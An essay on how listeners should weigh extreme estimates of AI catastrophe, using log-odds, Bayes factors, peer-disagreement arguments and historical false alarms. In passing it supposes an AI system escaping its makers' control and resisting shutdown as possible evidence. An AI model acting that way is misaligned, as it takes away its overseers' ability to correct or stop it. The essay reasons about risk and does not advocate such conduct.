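
Halving the log-odds pulls every number towards 50%, which suits a quiz with two possible answers but is hard to justify for AI catastrophe. The same method works with any other starting point, and the last column of the table shows each number moved halfway, in log-odds, towards 10%, the median answer in the 2024 survey.

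| Stated probability | Log-odds halved | Halfway to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.999999% | 99.99% | 99.97% |
| 99.9% | 96.9% | 91.3% |
| 99% | 90.9% | 76.8% |
| 95% | 81.3% | 59.2% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Moving a source's estimate halfway back to 10%, measured in log-odds, means taking the square root of the Bayes factor the source claims. To get from 10% to 99.9%, Yampolskiy needs evidence with a Bayes factor of 8,991. A listener who thinks he overrates his evidence could use the square root, about 95, which takes her from 10% to 91.3%.

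The choice of one half as the fraction is arbitrary. People in the quiz experiments who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time, so correcting their stated odds would take a fraction of about one fifth. A source with a good record on similar questions might deserve a fraction near 1. The method also works poorly for figures with many nines, since 99.999999% is still 99.97% after the listener has moved it halfway to 10%. Allowing for a flaw in the source's argument works better for these figures, because the chance of a flaw limits how high the result can go. A listener could also treat every such figure as 99.9% before shrinking it.

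A shrunken number is an estimate of what the source might have said with better judgement. The listener shouldn't simply adopt it, because she has other sources to consider.

### Whether this is ad hominem

Harms calls it ad hominem to hold Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence against them, and adds that the Bulldog knows almost nothing about the experiences and prior beliefs that led to that confidence. He thinks people should discuss ideas and generally not whether somebody has the right probability, which is a large part of why he detests talk of p(doom).

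The charge of ad hominem fits only when listeners can check the argument for themselves. Those who can't are relying on testimony, which is only as reliable as the person giving it. According to Collins and colleagues, critical thinking textbooks have traditionally listed appeals to authority and attacks on a speaker's credibility as fallacies, but scholars increasingly accept that both can be reasonable. It would be odd to count the authors' long experience in favour of their conclusion without also counting signs that they are overprecise against it. Harms himself relies on that experience to explain their pessimism.

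His point about hidden evidence is harder to dismiss, because someone who has worked on a problem for decades knows things that outsiders don't. But a listener can still ask how strong that evidence would have to be. Suppose she starts with a 10% probability of doom and learns only that the authors looked for a way to make superintelligence safe and failed. If they would have failed half the time even if superintelligence turns out to be safe, their failure has a Bayes factor of 2 and raises her estimate to 18%. Raising it to 99% would take a factor of 891. For that, they would have to have been about 99.9% likely to succeed if superintelligence turns out to be safe, which is implausible for a small group working on one of the hardest problems anyone has attempted.

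Researchers usually learn more from a failed search than the fact that it failed. They may know exactly why each idea failed, which could be much stronger evidence than the failure alone. But they can write those reasons down for other experts to check. Yudkowsky may have evidence he hasn't explained, which is a good reason not to call him irrational, but outsiders have little reason to share his confidence until he explains that evidence.

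Harms also writes that, as long as people are criticising overconfidence, the Bulldog should ask whether his own optimism is justified, since his 2.6% is more extreme than the average expert's view and far below the estimates of several people he respects. Harms thinks the Bulldog's own standards should bring him closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10%. This is a good argument, but it judges the Bulldog by his number, which Harms would prefer people not to do.

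### What near-certainty implies about informed critics

Someone who is near-certain about a disputed question must think that almost everyone who disagrees is badly mistaken. Philosophers have debated how much disagreement should lower a person's confidence. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have always been equally good at this, but one gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less sure of their answers.

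Adam Elga defends a general rule of this kind, the equal weight view. If you thought beforehand that another person was as likely as you to be right about a question, you should give their answer as much weight as your own when you disagree. Otherwise, Elga points out, a man could repeatedly disagree with an equally good judge, decide each time that he was right, and conclude that he was the better judge without ever checking an answer. The listeners who trust only people who agree with them make the same mistake.

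Thomas Kelly replies that it matters who reasoned well. If the first friend did the sum correctly, the evidence supports $43, and she has less reason to change her mind than the friend who made a mistake. This seems right about the two friends, but it doesn't much help someone at the next table who can't see the bill. A listener who can't tell which AI expert has reasoned correctly is in the same position, and Kelly's and Elga's views lead to much the same advice for her.

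A near-certain source must believe he is far more reliable than his critics. Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, and a critic gets 80% of such questions right. If the source and the critic make their mistakes independently, a source who is still 99.9% sure after hearing the critic disagree must believe that his own odds of being right are 3,996 to 1 (999 × 4). For LeCun's 0.01%, the odds are almost 40,000 to 1. A second such critic would multiply the odds by four again. Critics who have read the same books aren't independent, so each extra one counts for less, but LeCun's critics include both people with whom he shared the Turing Award.

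A source who is nearly certain can answer that his critics aren't his equals. If the second friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the first would have been right to ignore her. Some critics of the doom argument haven't read it. But Elga points out that in messy disputes, people disagree about so many related matters that they seldom regard their opponents as equals. Alarmists and dismissers disagree about how AI systems learn, what they will want and how fast they will improve, so each side can easily find reasons not to treat the other as an equal.

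Winning arguments with critics can also make a source too confident. Sempere has heard people worried about AI say that every newcomer has a different objection, and that they can answer each one individually. He thinks the objections need weighing together. People who find the whole idea implausible usually work on something else, so nobody spends years improving the case against it. Sempere, who puts the chance of doom at about 10%, compares this to religious apologists, who can answer nearly every objection because they have spent far more time on the subject than their opponents.

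Hinton has shown how a source can openly account for disagreement. In a question-and-answer session in June 2024, he said that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but that he doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower, and that a figure allowing for everybody's opinions would be about 10% to 20%. His own reasoning leads him to the first figure, and adjusting it for other people's views gives his all-things-considered probability, which is what he believes overall.

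The second figure is close to what the equal weight view implies. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, and going halfway from 50% to 5% in log-odds gives 19%. Hinton didn't say he had calculated anything, and TechSpot quotes him calling the 10% to 20% "just a wild guess".

People who repeat Hinton's view often give only one of the figures. The If Anyone Builds It website quotes the figure above 50%, correctly labels it as his personal estimate, and leaves out the lower figure. The Conversation gives only the 10% to 20% range and describes it as the chance of human extinction within three decades, but in TechSpot's quotation that range is the chance that AI will take over. A reader could think Hinton is much more or much less alarmed than he is, depending on which article they read.

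A listener who hears only from Hinton should prefer the lower figure, because it reflects more information. But the higher one is better for combining many experts' opinions, because if every expert has already moved towards the others, averaging their answers counts the popular view repeatedly.

Yampolskiy's 99.9% and LeCun's 0.01% would both look more reasonable as estimates made before allowing for mistakes in the speaker's own reasoning. Sempere's impression is that some of the people most worried about AI never make that allowance. Asking a source for their estimates before and after making it would show whether they have. If Yampolskiy gave his own estimate and the median answer of 10% equal weight in log odds, he would arrive at 91%, and LeCun would arrive at 0.3%.

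### How a source can regain trust

A near-certain source can best show that he isn't overprecise with a record of predictions that someone else has scored. Suppose he has an 81% chance of being overprecise, and overprecise people are right 90% of the time when they say 99%. If he has made 50 unrelated predictions at 99% and all of them came true, the chance that he is overprecise falls to about 4%. With one miss, it falls to 29%. Few people who talk about AI catastrophe have published close to 50 such predictions.

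A poor record is also informative. Sempere once met someone who put the chance of AI doom by 2070 at 96% but was badly calibrated on an online test that uses ordinary questions. Such tests show whether the answers a person gives with 99% confidence are right about 99% of the time. They can't show whether the person is right about superintelligence, and in the persuasion tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no connection with long-term estimates of risk.

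A source can also say in advance what evidence would change his mind. This commits him to a prediction about that evidence, because a consistent person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities he expects to hold after new evidence comes in. Yampolskiy, at 99.9%, leaves a 0.1% chance of no catastrophe. Suppose he said he would drop to 50% if researchers correctly predicted the goals of several new AI systems before training them. He would have to give that result a probability of at most 0.2%, because a 0.2% chance of ending up at 50% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Similarly, if LeCun would go up to 10% after seeing an AI system escape its makers' control and resist shutdown, he must give that event at most one chance in 1,000. Each would then have made a bold prediction that others may be able to check long before the end of the century.

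If the event happens and the source changes his estimate as promised, his prediction was wrong, but he has shown that he responds to evidence. If he instead finds a reason to keep his old number, listeners have good grounds to stop treating it as an estimate.

Past changes of mind are evidence of the same kind. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. A consistent person at 20% has up to a one in four chance of reaching 80% at some point, so a change this large isn't suspicious. It shows that he adjusts his number in response to something, but not that he responded to the right things. Public alarm about AI also grew a great deal in those two years, so a listener would want to know which evidence moved him.

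Smaller corrections are easier to verify. Harms says that the Bulldog readily acknowledged some errors in his review and changed his views in response, and that this was a big part of why Harms thought a reply was worth writing. Harms also admitted that he had read "RLHF" too narrowly.

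## Whether alarmists and dismissers are judged by the same standard

Karnofsky's rule of thumb applies equally to alarmists and dismissers, since it rejects any estimate of the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He proposed it in August 2022 for a narrower question than the usual p(doom), which was whether AI systems would take over if somebody very soon developed AI powerful enough to transform the world. Even with that assumption, he called the question far from easy. Karnofsky also argued against Yudkowsky in *Success without dignity*, where he gives humanity a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding a takeover even if the field working on the danger hardly grows.

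Few people are above the upper limit. They include Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark, at more than 90%. LeCun, Andreessen and Booch are below the lower limit, but so are many people who sound moderate, such as the technology journalist Casey Newton, at 5%, and the Bulldog, at 2.6%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, at least half of the researchers gave less than 10%.

Some of these people would meet the standard on Karnofsky's question, because it assumes that powerful AI is coming. For example, someone who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe overall, but only a 25% chance that anyone will build superintelligence, would put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if somebody does, leaving aside other routes to disaster.

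Karnofsky's limits of 10% and 90% are equally far from 50% when measured in odds (1 to 9 and 9 to 1). But the lower limit is the same as the median answer in the 2024 survey, while the upper limit is 81 times higher in odds. A band of the same width centred on 10% would run from 1.2% to 50%. Newton and the Bulldog would fall inside it, while Hendrycks, at above 80%, and Kokotajlo, at 70% to 80%, would fall outside. Whether two sources on opposite sides are equally extreme therefore depends on the probability a listener starts from.

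### Reasons for treating the sides differently

A dismisser can say that an AI catastrophe is a specific event that has never happened, so it deserves a low starting probability until someone provides evidence. Forecasters often take their starting probability from a reference class, a set of similar cases whose outcomes they can count. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected the reference classes that people have used for superhuman AI, which as far as he knew nobody had tried to do before. He notes that on some accounts reference classes are the best starting point for a forecast, even though they often feel unintuitive, but he also says that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented.

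An alarmist can answer that the dismisser is the one describing a specific event. Harms writes that the scenario in which humans remain in power could fail in many ways. People would have to keep control of every system able to take power from them, year after year, through accidents, wars and commercial rivalry. Safety sounds improbable when described in that much detail, but so does doom when described as a rogue machine killing eight billion people with a designed virus. Each side can make its own outcome sound more likely by keeping it vague and describing the other in detail.

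A listener can avoid this by describing both outcomes equally broadly, as AI either causing a catastrophe this century or not. No technology has wiped out humanity so far, so dismissers still have the advantage that a starting probability of 1% is easier to defend than one of 99%. But this advantage belongs only in the starting probability. If a listener starts from a low probability because doom is unprecedented and then demands extra evidence from alarmists because their claim is extraordinary, the listener counts the same consideration twice.

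High stakes are a reason to act on a small probability of catastrophe, but not to believe a larger one. They therefore don't earn alarmists the benefit of the doubt, though some people think they do. A family that insures its house doesn't expect it to burn down. A precaution that would prevent a catastrophe is worth taking if the probability of the catastrophe is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the loss. At 2.6%, the loss has to be more than about 38 times the cost, and at LeCun's 0.01%, more than 10,000 times. The Bulldog reasons this way. He thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, but calls the situation very dire and wants the world to do much more to prevent one.

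Exaggerating the danger also does harm. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay that warns against relying too much on Yudkowsky, says it leads people to neglect other risks, makes them anxious, and makes everyone who works on the problem look irrational. Someone who raises their probability estimate to be on the safe side makes it harder for others to weigh these harms against the danger.

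Alarmists can fairly complain that if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to say they were right, while until then each safe year seems to count against them. How much a safe year should count depends on when they expect the danger. Yampolskiy gave humanity about one chance in a thousand of lasting a century. If the risk were the same in every decade, each decade would have a 50% chance of passing safely, because ten 50% chances multiply to about one in a thousand. LeCun thinks a safe decade is practically certain, so a safe decade would favour his view over Yampolskiy's by a factor of 2, and a single safe year would favour it by a factor of about 1.07. If the danger begins only when somebody builds superintelligence, the safe years before that are hardly evidence for either view.

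Dismissers look right every year until a catastrophe happens, and may never be held accountable if one does. So a listener should give little credit to a reputation earned only because no catastrophe has happened yet. But this doesn't make alarmists any more likely to be right, because being hard to test doesn't make a claim more probable.

### Failed alarms and failed reassurances

Each side can point to the other's past mistakes. In 1798 Thomas Malthus warned that population tends to outgrow the food supply, yet farmers now feed about eight times as many people. Yudkowsky's early forecasts are a closer comparison. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he argued until at least 1999, when he was about 20, that advanced nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, would probably arrive suddenly and cause human extinction by default. He guessed it would arrive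 "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his small team's AI to surpass humans "probably around 2008 or 2010", though he called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding.

Both dates were wrong. But nobody has tested whether such nanotechnology would be deadly, because nobody has built it. The claim in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could also go untested if nobody builds superintelligence.

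*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* acknowledges that it selects examples that make Yudkowsky look bad, and that a complete survey would surely reflect better on him. A commenter thought the title should have made clear that the essay was a case against him. Yudkowsky has also disavowed his work from before 2003. The examples are some evidence that he states dramatic views too confidently, but they can't show how often he does so, because the essay doesn't count the predictions he got right.

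Leaded petrol is a well-documented case of a failed reassurance. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead in petrol would be a serious menace to public health. Thomas Midgley, the chief chemist at General Motors, replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He thought the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. By the mid-1970s, cars in the United States and Europe were releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year, and scientists later found that even small amounts damage children's brains. Soviet officials also vouched for the safety of their nuclear reactors before one exploded at Chernobyl in 1986.

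Needleman and Gee say that people like Midgley mistake "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm". Alarmists can make the opposite mistake by treating the lack of a known way to control a superintelligence as proof that none exists.

Examples alone don't show whether false alarms are more common than wrongly ignored warnings. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner tried to count the false alarms. They found 88 cases in which someone had claimed that governments had regulated a harmless thing or overreacted to a minor risk, and accepted only four as false alarms: swine flu in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In about a third of the cases the danger was real, and in another third scientists had not settled the question. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that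 governments wrongly ignored.

Hansen and Tickner's count can't support that conclusion. They included only alarms that led to regulation, which leaves out the scare about the MMR vaccine and autism. A hostile article published by Cambridge Network makes this objection, and adds that they relied on their own judgement of whether the evidence of safety was strong enough. They also didn't count all warnings and reassurances, so they can't say what share of either was wrong. Even among their four cases, one false alarm did serious harm, because the government's response to swine flu led to some deaths.

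Even a complete count wouldn't help with extinction, because only survivors can keep such a record. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with ten warnings of extinction. On 500 of them, every warning is baseless. On the other 500, each warning has a 10% chance of being right, so about 174 of these planets survive all ten. Historians on all 674 surviving planets will find the same record of ten false alarms. Historians on a surviving dangerous planet could therefore say, as truthfully as those on a safe one, that everyone who predicted their extinction has been wrong so far.

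Survival is still some evidence of safety in this example, because half of the planets were dangerous at the start but only 26% of the survivors are. Philosophers disagree about whether people who know of only one planet can reason this way. Extinction would leave nobody to record that a reassurance had failed. Lesser disasters are easier to learn from, because people survive a famine or an epidemic and can record that the warning was right. Leaded petrol and Chernobyl appear on lists of failed reassurances for the same reason.

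### Double standards in practice

Many people ignore alarm by default. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, opens by saying that when most people scream that the sky is falling, "they can safely be ignored". It makes an exception for Yudkowsky because he took superintelligence seriously early on and helped introduce the founders of Google DeepMind to their first funder. These facts show that he is influential, but not that his forecasts are accurate.

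*Book review*, a post about the same book on the Bayesian Investor blog, defends the default more carefully. The blogger thinks aspiring superforecasters should start by assuming that nothing ever happens, and says this habit has paid off in the stock market. But it also made the blogger complacent about COVID, after a century of pandemics that did less harm to the United States than alarmists had predicted. The blogger therefore recommends starting with a strong presumption that apocalyptic warnings are hype, but being ready to change one's mind.

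Andreessen's 0% is a forecast about everything people might build, though this default can make it sound like common sense. He needs reasons for it, just as Yampolskiy does for 99.9%.

*Book review* also recommends Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. The rule seems to favour alarmists who say that disaster is possible, but it counts against those who put the chance at 99.9%, because they are also saying that avoiding disaster is almost impossible. The post applies the rule in both directions, taking the book's warnings seriously but calling the book "implausibly certain of doom" and its authors overconfident in dismissing some safety strategies.

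A review that criticises only one side's certainty isn't necessarily biased, since it may cover only that side's book. Some critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* hardly mention its certainty anyway. Transformer's *Book Review* mostly criticises the prose, and assumptions that aren't justified well enough, such as that an AI with strange goals would necessarily exterminate us.

The dispute between Harms and the Bulldog is more revealing, because each accuses the other side of overconfidence. Harms objects that the Bulldog described Yudkowsky and Soares as 99.9% sure. He guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of a catastrophe if somebody builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment. According to Harms, Yudkowsky avoids giving a number, partly because his estimates have been so unstable. Harms accepts that it is fair to criticise Yudkowsky for overconfidence,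 but credits him with "a healthy dose of humility". He is harder on people whose estimates are below 5%, whom he calls overconfident or uninformed. The equivalent limit on the other side would be 95%, and Harms's own guess puts Yudkowsky above it.

A reader of Harms's essay pointed out that the Bulldog's 2.6% is close to 5%, the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Converted to odds, 2.6% is about half the median, while 99% is almost 1,900 times the median. The reader also thought "confident" should describe how sure people are of their number, not how close it is to 0% or 100%. The Bulldog says he is very uncertain, so by this definition he is less confident than Yudkowsky. But the probability a person gives should already include their uncertainty about whether the event will happen. If they also say they are unsure of the number, they can only mean that new evidence might change it a lot,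 and someone at 99% can say that as easily as someone at 1%.

People also tend to look for bad motives only on the other side. Hansen and Tickner suspect some industry groups of manufacturing doubt about dangers, while the Cambridge Network article suggests that the European Environment Agency, which published their study, has an environmentalist mission. In the AI debate, a commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* worries that effective altruists have a record of "low-balling" the danger in public. One example is Karnofsky's 2016 statement that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Readers could easily mistake this lower bound for his estimate.

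Motives are easy to find on both sides. LeCun worked for Meta, which develops AI, when he gave his figure, and Yudkowsky founded an institute that works on the danger and has a book to sell. A motive should lower trust only to the extent that it makes someone more likely to make a false claim. Control over the evidence is more serious than a motive. General Motors paid a government bureau to test the lead additive on animals, on terms that let the additive's manufacturer approve draft reports before publication. Anyone who learned this had good reason to distrust both the results and the company's opinion of them.

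### The swap test

A listener can check herself for a double standard by imagining the opposite claim, made with the same confidence, kind of evidence and expertise. If she would judge that source differently, she should be able to say why. Having thought one outcome more likely from the start is a good reason, but disliking the conclusion isn't.

Kraus quotes an essay that Yudkowsky posted on April Fool's Day in 2022, ostensibly as a joke. Yudkowsky begins, "It's obvious at this point that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem," and adds that humanity won't even try very hard. If an equally experienced researcher wrote that humanity is obviously going to solve the problem, and without trying very hard, most people would ask how anyone could know that. They wouldn't be satisfied if the researcher replied that he had spent twenty years looking for an insurmountable obstacle and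 hadn't found one. By the same standard, spending twenty years looking for a solution without finding one doesn't make it obvious that humanity will fail.

LeCun's opposite would be a researcher who argues that a machine can be intelligent without caring about anyone, and who puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe below 0.01%. The premise is true, but the estimate doesn't follow from it, because engineers might build machines that do care. LeCun's estimate likewise doesn't follow from his premise that a machine can be intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone.

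The listener's starting probability can still justify different verdicts. The table shows how strong the evidence would have to be for each claim and its reverse if she started from 10%.

| Source | Stated probability | Bayes factor needed | Reversed probability | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 8,991 for | 0.1% | 111 against |
| Yudkowsky, to Roose | 99.5% | 1,791 for | 0.5% | 22 against |
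| LeCun | 0.01% | 1,111 against | 99.99% | 89,991 for |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | 4 against | 97.4% | 337 for |

A listener who starts with a 10% probability of doom can fairly accept an estimate of 0.5% after seeing evidence against doom with a Bayes factor of 22. The same listener can fairly reject an estimate of 99.5% if the evidence for doom is only that strong. A listener who starts at 50% does not have this reason to treat the two estimates differently.

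The test also applies to critics. Reversed, the Spectator reviewer's remark becomes advice to ignore most people who say that everything will be fine. That would be bad advice about ordinary dangers, because most such reassurances turn out to be right, so the reviewer has a legitimate reason to ignore alarm more readily than reassurance. But that reason comes from experience with ordinary dangers, which is a much weaker guide to superintelligence.

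### Who changed their minds in 2025 and 2026

AI systems became much more capable in 2025 and 2026, and some alarming incidents occurred, but the best-known near-certain sources don't seem to have changed their views. Yampolskiy's recent figures are within his earlier range, and LeCun still thinks the danger is very small. The 99.5% Yudkowsky gave Roose is consistent with his older "above 95%". The listed figures for Andreessen and Booch are too old to show whether they have changed their minds.

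One dismisser, the software engineer known as 15, who founded the website 15.ai, wrote in September 2026 that recent progress hadn't changed his p(doom) much and that it was below 1%. He called an AI proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, "awesome", but didn't believe the "hype" about doomsday. A day later he explained that he meant human extinction by 2100, and that he expected people would always find ways to intervene, even as AI became much more advanced. Since he already expected AI to become much more capable, an impressive proof gave him little reason to change his number. An incident in which people tried to stop an AI system and failed would be much stronger evidence against his view.

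Some people with less extreme views did change their estimates. The political streamer Destiny raised his during a debate in February 2026, in response to arguments rather than an incident, and lists now give it as 5%. Kokotajlo went from 70% in 2023 to between 70% and 80% in April 2025, a small change even when expressed as odds.

Large changes in odds look small as percentages near 0% and 100%, so people with extreme estimates may respond to evidence without seeming to. Suppose that the events of 2025 and 2026 were ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% should then have gone up to 53%, an obvious change. LeCun should have gone from 0.01% to 0.1%, and Yampolskiy from 99.9% to 99.99%, and both would have sounded much the same. If the events had instead been ten times as likely in a safe world, Yampolskiy should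 have come down only to 99%. A listener has to ask for a near-certain source's odds before and after new evidence to find out whether the source has responded to it.
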